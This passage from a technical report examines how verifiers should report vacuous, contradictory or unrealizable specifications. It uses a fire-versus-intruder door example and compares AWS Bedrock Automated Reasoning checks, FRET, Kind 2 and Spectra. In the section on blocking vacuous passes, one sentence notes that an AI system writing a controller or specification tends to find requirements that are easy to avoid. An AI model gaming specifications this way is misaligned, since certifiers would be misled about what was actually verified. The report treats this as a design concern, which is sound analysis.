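The rulebook ranks "don't get blocked" first and "keep the path short" last. Lane keeping and clearance come between them, with neither ranked above the other. Path $b$ is then better than $a$, and $c$ is better than both $d$ and $a$, but neither $b$ nor $c$ is better than the other. Path $b$ is best if lane keeping ranks above clearance, and $c$ is best if clearance ranks higher.

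Even with the incomplete ranking, a verifier can guarantee that the car never chooses $a$ or $d$ when all four paths are available. Whoever writes the planner decides between $b$ and $c$. Censi and colleagues regard this freedom as an advantage for behaviour that nobody cares about, but it is harder to defend when the unranked rules concern fires and burglars.

Combining two rulebooks can also erase a disagreement about the ranking. If the fire officer ranks $R_1$ at least as high as $R_2$ and the security manager ranks $R_2$ at least as high as $R_1$, the combined rulebook ranks the two rules equally. Censi and colleagues allow an engineer to merge rules of equal rank into a weighted sum with any positive weights. For a door that must be either locked or unlocked, the larger weight would then decide every double alarm, and the engineer who chose the weights might not know that anyone had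 disagreed.

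## How should a verifier report an inconsistent specification?

Under Definition B.1 of Dalrymple and colleagues, a verifier returns a set of scores between 0 and 1. These scores alone can't show whether the specification is inconsistent. A score of 0 may mean that the policy is bad or that the task is impossible. A score of 1 may mean that the controller responds correctly to every alarm or that no alarm ever sounds in the model. A bad policy calls for retraining, an impossible task for rewriting the rules, and a model without alarms for repairing the model.

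### What the score leaves out

For low scores, it helps to report the best attainable score $\psi^*(m)$ as well. A policy's shortfall then splits into two parts:

$$1 - \psi(\pi, m) = \big(1 - \psi^*(m)\big) + \big(\psi^*(m) - \psi(\pi, m)\big).$$

A policy's shortfall from a perfect score of 1 has two parts. If $\psi^*(m)$ is the best attainable score in world model $m$, then $1 - \psi^*(m)$ is unavoidable under this specification and world model, and a better policy could recover the rest. In the model where both alarms sound together with probability 0.001 a day, the best attainable score over a year is 0.694. If a policy scores 0.65 (an invented figure), 0.306 of its shortfall is unavoidable and 0.044 is recoverable. A verifier that can't compute $\psi^*(m)$ exactly can report a proven upper bound on it, which gives a lower bound on the unavoidable part.

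This doesn't help with a perfect score, because both parts are then 0 whether or not the proof tested anything. The scale on which Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers doesn't help either, because it measures how certain the verifier's claim is, and a claim about no executions can be completely certain. The scale runs from Level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, through increasingly thorough testing, to Level 9, a sound bound on the probability of failure. Level 10 also requires a proof short enough for people to read and check. The proof from contradictory assumptions takes four steps, so it would qualify for Level 10.

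The score can also be undecided. Dalrymple and colleagues allow a verifier to run indefinitely and produce more and more accurate estimates. If it has only narrowed the score to between 0.2 and 1 when time runs out, the system hasn't passed, but nobody has shown that it fails. (Their condition for such a verifier is $V_\psi(\pi, m, t) \subseteq V_\psi(\pi, m, t')$ for $t \leq t'$, which lets the sets grow but never shrink. The inclusion is probably the wrong way round.)

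### Seven verdicts

A verifier should therefore report a verdict and its evidence along with the score. The table combines checks from the earlier sections and applies them to the door. The scores are worst cases and assume no limit on how often the alarms sound unless the example states one.

| Verdict | Door example | Score | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds, with witnesses | The sensible controller, assuming $A_1$ (no double alarms) | 1 | A proof, and traces in which each alarm sounds and the door responds correctly |
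| Holds vacuously | A door that never locks, in a model with no working intruder sensor | 1 | A proof, and a second proof that the intruder alarm never sounds |
| Assumptions contradictory, so no verdict on the policy | Any controller, assuming both $A_1$ and $A_3$ (a double alarm at step 0) | 1 | A derivation of "false" from the two assumptions |
| Policy fails, but another complies | A door that never locks, assuming $A_1$ | 0 | A trace in which the intruder alarm sounds and the door stays unlocked, and the sensible controller with its proof |
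| No policy complies | Any controller, if double alarms are possible | 0 | The counterstrategy of sounding both alarms, and the core $\{R_1, R_2\}$ |
| Partial guarantee only | A controller that gives the fire alarm priority, if double alarms are possible | 0 for the original rules, 1 for the narrowed ones | A proof of the narrowed rules, a list of the changes, and the counterstrategy against the original rules |
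| Undecided | A building too large for the verifier to finish | Between 0 and 1 | A record of which checks finished |

The order of the checks matters, because a proof means little until somebody knows that the assumptions are consistent:

1. Look for a trace of the world model that meets all the assumptions. If there is none, report the contradiction and stop.
2. Try to prove that the policy meets the requirements. If this succeeds, look for a witness for each requirement among the policy's own traces that meet the assumptions.
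3. If the policy fails, check whether any other policy would succeed.
4. If none would, find a core and look for a weaker specification that some policy can meet.

The witnesses in step 2 have to come from the policy's own traces, because a policy can make assumptions fail even when they are consistent. The muting controller did this when the specification assumed regular alarm tests.

If any step runs out of time, the verifier should report what it has established so far. For example, if step 3 doesn't finish, it should report that the policy failed and that it is unknown whether a better one exists.

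Each requirement also needs its own verdict, because one requirement can have a witness when another doesn't, as with $R_1$ and $R_2$ in the model with no intruder sensor. Even two good verdicts can leave out the conflict between the rules. Under $A_1$, both of the door's rules hold with witnesses, but the report should add that no policy complies without $A_1$, so that a building manager knows to ask about the wiring.

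### Which evidence can an outsider check cheaply?

A regulator or customer may not trust the developer's verifier, or may lack the computing power to repeat its work. Dalrymple and colleagues note that checking a proof of compliance is much easier than finding a system that has one, and that the checker needs only a few hundred lines of human-written code. People then need to understand the checker, but not the system or the proof.

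Traces take even less computation to check. A finite-state model can represent an infinite trace as a beginning followed by a loop that repeats forever. An outsider checks that the model and the policy allow each step, then evaluates the requirements along the trace. The time needed grows with the trace length times the formula length. Replaying a trace is enough to confirm a witness or a policy's failure.

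An alternative policy or a counterstrategy takes more work, because it has to succeed against every opponent. A model checker can confirm that it does, but a person may struggle to understand the result. Maoz and Ringert describe a smaller, symbolic form of counterstrategy for their specification language Spectra. It groups similar states and labels them with conditions that show how the environment forces a violation.

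To check an unrealizable core, an outsider needs one counterstrategy that defeats the whole core and, for each requirement in it, a policy that meets all the others. For $\{R_1, R_2, R_3\}$ under $A_1$, checking these takes four runs of a model checker. Checking that a specification has no other core is much harder, since there can be exponentially many.

The statement "The tool found no contradiction" comes with no certificate, so an outsider should ask instead for a trace that meets the assumptions. No logical certificate can show that $A_1$ is true of the building, or that a formula captures what the fire officer meant.

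A list of the assumptions that a proof used is also useful evidence. The model checker Kind 2 computes "inductive validity cores", which are parts of a model that suffice for the proof. If such a core for the sensible controller doesn't include $A_3$, the controller's proof still holds without $A_3$.

### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Automated Reasoning checks, a feature of Amazon Web Services (AWS) Bedrock, already distinguish several of these verdicts. Bedrock is a service for running language models, and the checks compare a chatbot's answers with a company's rules on, say, parental leave. AWS calls the set of rules a "policy", which is a specification in this report's terms.

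According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, several language models first translate the user's question and the chatbot's answer into premises and claims, and an SMT solver then compares these with the rules. For example, if a full-time employee with 18 months' service asks whether they are eligible for parental leave and the chatbot says yes, the premises are `isFullTime = true` and `tenureMonths = 18`, and the claim is `eligibleForParentalLeave = true`.

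In effect, the solver has to determine whether the claim could be true and whether it could be false, given the rules and premises. The four combinations correspond to four types of finding, and three more types cover cases without a definite answer:

| Finding | Can the claim be true? | Can it be false? | What AWS returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| VALID | Yes | No | The translation, the rules that prove the claim, and a scenario in which it is true |
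| INVALID | No | Yes | The translation and the rules that the claim breaks |
| SATISFIABLE | Yes | Yes | The translation, a scenario in which the claim is true, and one in which it is false |
| IMPOSSIBLE | No | No | The translation and any rules that conflict with the premises or each other |
| TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS | – | – | Up to two competing translations, and up to two scenarios that show how they differ |
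| TOO_COMPLEX | – | – | No translation, rules or scenarios |
| NO_TRANSLATIONS | – | – | No translation, rules or scenarios |

Contradictory premises entail every claim (the principle of explosion), so a verifier that checked only whether the claim could be false would report the IMPOSSIBLE case as a proof. AWS avoids this by also checking whether the claim could be true.

The scenario that accompanies VALID is a set of values for the variables. If these values satisfy both the rules and the premises, they prove that the two are consistent, and anyone can check this by substituting the values into the formulas. AWS recommends keeping the scenario and the supporting rules as an audit record. AWS also attaches a warning if a translated statement is true or false regardless of the rules. For example, "you are either eligible or not eligible" is true under any consistent rules, but it doesn't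 help the employee.

One answer can produce several findings, and AWS takes the worst as the overall result. The order from worst to best is TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS, IMPOSSIBLE, INVALID, SATISFIABLE, VALID. It makes sense to rank IMPOSSIBLE as worse than INVALID. An application can respond to an INVALID finding by sending the language model the rules the answer violated and asking for a correction. Rewriting the answer doesn't help with an IMPOSSIBLE finding, because the opposite answer would fail too. But an application that reads only the overall result could miss an INVALID finding when there is also an IMPOSSIBLE one.

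### Two causes of IMPOSSIBLE

AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* gives two causes of an IMPOSSIBLE finding. The user may have said something contradictory, such as being both full-time and part-time, in which case the application should ask for clarification. Or the rules may conflict, in which case the company has to repair them. AWS's example has two rules:

- **Rule A:** Full-time employees are eligible for leave.
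- **Rule B:** Employees with six months' service or less are not eligible for leave.

These rules have the same structure as the door's. They are satisfiable together, but they conflict for a full-time employee with three months' service. AWS states that conflicting rules make every request that involves them IMPOSSIBLE. Under AWS's own definitions, though, this should happen only when the premises trigger both rules. If an employee mentions three months' service but not their hours, the rules and premises are consistent. The two rules then imply that the employee is part-time, so the solver would approve a chatbot's claim that they are. The hidden claim in these rules is that no new employee works full-time, just as the door's rules implied that the alarms never sound together.

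The solver can draw this conclusion because the rules treat employment status like any other variable. AWS's variables have a name, a type and a description, but no label that separates facts about the employee from decisions the company makes. With such a label, a tool could check whether the rules allow at least one decision for each possible employee, which is a realizability check for a single moment in time.

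AWS suggests merging the two rules into one that makes full-time employees with more than six months' service eligible. This removes the conflict but loses Rule B. If the chatbot then tells a full-time employee with three months' service that they are eligible, the finding should be SATISFIABLE, because no remaining rule forbids it. Narrowing Rule A and keeping Rule B would also remove the conflict, and that answer would still be INVALID.

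Another common cause of IMPOSSIBLE findings is a "bare assertion", meaning a rule with no trigger. Some bare assertions are useful, such as a rule that an account balance is never negative. But a rule that states only `eligibleForParentalLeave` makes everyone eligible, so a user who mentions not being eligible contradicts it. The fire code rule that the door must be unlocked at all times is also a bare assertion.

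The two causes of IMPOSSIBLE can be hard to separate. Contradictory premises are a fault in the input (or its translation), and contradictory rules are a fault in the specification. But sometimes the premises and the rules are each consistent but contradict each other, as with a user who has a negative account balance or a full-time employee with three months' service. The user has probably made a mistake, whereas the employee has exposed a fault in the rules. A solver can't tell which kind of fault it has found without knowing whether such a person could exist, just as it can't tell whether the door's two alarms can sound together.

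AWS also looks for conflicts before any user asks a question, by generating a quality report each time it builds a rule set. According to AWS's *AutomatedReasoningPolicyDefinitionQualityReport*, the report's list of conflicts contains only the identifiers of rules that "may conflict". The list doesn't pair the rules up or describe a situation in which they clash. An example for each conflict, such as the employee with three months' service, would make it easier to tell real conflicts from false alarms.

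Even a VALID finding may not account for everything in the input. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who can submit homework late "because I have a fake doctor's note". If the rules have no variable for whether a note is genuine, the finding may be VALID. AWS will probably list the fake note among the parts it couldn't translate, so an application should check that list too. The checks return findings but don't block anything, so the application has to handle them.

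AWS is also automating the repair of rules. *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announces two workflows for this, one of them for customers who have written tests in ordinary language. A repair guided by tests could remove a conflict by dropping a rule that no test covers. A good set of tests would therefore include, for each rule, an answer that breaks that rule.

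### What engineering tools report

Tools for engineers provide more evidence about conflicts, partly because engineers can understand it. If Spectra can't construct a controller, the engineer can ask for a core, which the editor highlights in the specification, or for a counterstrategy to play against. Spectra also highlights assumptions and requirements that are trivially true or false. If the system can force the environment to break its assumptions, Spectra can show a strategy for doing so and a minimal set of responsible assumptions.

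FRET, a requirements tool from NASA, accepts rules in a restricted form of English and translates them into temporal logic. Its realizability check returns realizable, unrealizable, inconsistent or unknown. If the rules are unrealizable, FRET computes all the minimal cores and displays them in a diagram, with a simulation of each conflict.

Listing all the cores can correct a plausible but wrong diagnosis. An earlier analysis of an infusion pump, which delivers drugs to patients, attributed the inconsistency to two requirements that set different flow rates in certain situations. FRET found eight cores, but none consisted of those two requirements alone, because the pump could satisfy both by never entering the modes where the rates differed. They conflicted only when combined with a third requirement, which forced the pump into one of those modes.

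Kind 2 is one of the engines that perform this check for FRET. According to Kind 2's *Contract Check*, the tool illustrates a conflict with a trace that ends in a deadlock. The last step gives inputs for which no output is acceptable, along with a set of conflicting constraints. For the door, the inputs would be the double alarm and the constraints would be $R_1$ and $R_2$. On request, Kind 2 also checks whether an unrealizable specification is at least satisfiable, which distinguishes the door's two rules from an outright contradiction. It separately checks whether the environment can meet the assumptions made about it.

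To detect vacuity, Kind 2 checks whether a conditional property always holds and, at the same time, whether its trigger can occur. Commercial hardware model checkers commonly do the same by generating a "cover" check for the trigger of each conditional assertion. When Kind 2 analyses a component separately, it considers only that component's stated assumptions, so it may report that a trigger can occur when the surrounding system would never produce it. Users can also turn the trigger check off.

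The check for triggers matters even when no controller exists yet. In a test on requirements for an experimental aircraft, FRET's developers changed a rule so that the aircraft had to fly faster than 30 knots while hovering, and removed the rule that it starts in hover mode. To their surprise, the requirements were realizable, because a controller could avoid hover mode. Restoring the removed rule made the requirements unrealizable.

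| Fault | Spectra | FRET with Kind 2 | Automated Reasoning checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty assumptions or premises | Highlights trivially false assumptions, and sets that the system can force the environment to break | Checks whether the environment can meet the assumptions | IMPOSSIBLE |
| Vacuous success | Highlights trivially true parts | Checks whether triggers can occur | Warning if a statement is always true |
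| Conflicting requirements | Core and counterstrategy | All minimal cores, and a trace that ends in a deadlock | List of rules that may conflict |
| No answer | Possible if the search takes too long | "Unknown" | TOO_COMPLEX or TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS |

### Incomplete results for a dressing robot

A recent use of FRET shows why "undecided" needs its own verdict. In *Plenty to FRET About*, Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026) translated 146 requirements for a robot that helps people get dressed into 117 distinct formal ones. They checked six categories of requirements separately, and FRET divided each into groups of related requirements. In the safety category, Kind 2 crashed on one group, ran out of time on two and found four unrealizable. It also timed out several times in the category on the team's capabilities and authority. A report that listed only the conflicts would make the unfinished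 groups appear to have passed.

Chakraborty and colleagues attribute the four unrealizable safety groups to missing assumptions about the robot's initial state. They also found a conflict between two rules about spoken commands. One requires the robot to confirm a command immediately if there is any ambiguity or risk. The other requires it to use several modes of communication before confirming an incomplete command. The robot can't follow both rules when a command is both ambiguous and incomplete.

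Chakraborty and colleagues propose changing the first rule so that, after any ambiguity or risk, the robot uses several modes before it confirms. However, the new rule no longer requires any confirmation, because "before" in FRET's semantics holds if the later event never happens. They repeated the check after the change but don't report the result. Even a "realizable" verdict would need a witness in which the robot confirms a command, since a robot that never confirms one also satisfies the rule.

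FRET's realizability check, which ignores probabilities, also simplified the specification. The rule about incomplete commands needs to hold only with a probability above 0.9, but the check treats it as absolute. This makes the requirement stricter, so a verdict of "realizable" would also apply to the original specification, but "unrealizable" might not. The conflict found here probably does apply, because when both triggers occur together, an immediate confirmation reduces the probability of using other modes first to 0.

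A verifier that checks each category of requirements separately can miss conflicts between categories, such as one between a safety rule and a communication rule. Its report should therefore state which requirements it checked together and whether it simplified any of them.

### Conflicting requirements in certification

Safety standards already treat conflicting requirements as a defect. DO-178C, the main standard for software in civil aircraft, requires developers to verify that requirements are accurate and consistent. "Consistent" could mean either satisfiable or realizable, and the door's rules are satisfiable but not realizable. Developers may check the requirements by manual review, but experience at Bosch suggests that manual review often misses conflicts that arise only in certain situations.

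DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, requires developers to describe and justify the assumptions behind each formal analysis. For the door, they would have to explain why the two alarms can't sound together, not just list $A_1$ in the proof.

The people who audit specifications for ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme will face a similar task. The programme's AI agents could produce far more proofs than people can read, so it would help auditors to have certificates that point them to the doubtful parts of a specification, such as a requirement without a witness or an assumption that prevents a conflict.

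### Block or flag a vacuous pass?

Contradictory assumptions should block certification, because the proof covers no executions. An undecided result shouldn't count as a pass either. If no policy can satisfy the specification, the owner may still accept a partial guarantee, provided the certificate names the weaker specification. A vacuous pass is harder to handle, because it may be a serious fault or harmless.

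In IBM's record, every vacuous pass pointed to a real problem. This favours blocking, at least for the simple kind of vacuity that IBM's tool could detect. Blocking also makes sense if an AI system writes the controller or the specification, because a search for anything that passes will tend to find requirements that are easy to avoid. Another reason to block is that reviewers can ignore a warning.

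Many vacuous passes are harmless. For example, a rule that a reactor must shut down when it overheats passes vacuously in a model where the reactor never overheats. Blocking certification over such a pass can encourage the wrong repair. The quickest way to get the reactor certified would be to delete the shutdown rule, which leaves no requirement to shut down if the model is wrong about the cooling. A better repair is to add cooling failures to the model, so that the verifier has to test the shutdown. Both changes remove the vacuous pass, so a certifier should check what changed, not just whether the warning has gone.

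A reasonable compromise is to block every vacuous pass until a named person explains it in writing, starting with the most surprising ones. An explanation might be that the design prevents the emergency that would trigger the requirement, or that another requirement already covers the case. If the engineer has stated that the system may not prevent a trigger, only a witness should remove the block. Writing these explanations takes time. If 20% of requirements passed vacuously, as at IBM, a specification with 500 requirements would need about 100 explanations in the first run, though probably far fewer later.

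A run-time monitor can also check the explanation. If $R_2$ passes only because the intruder alarm never sounds in the model, the certificate should list $\mathsf{G}\,\neg l$ as an assumption. The monitor can then watch for the alarm, and the first time it sounds, the operators will know that nobody has verified how the door responds.
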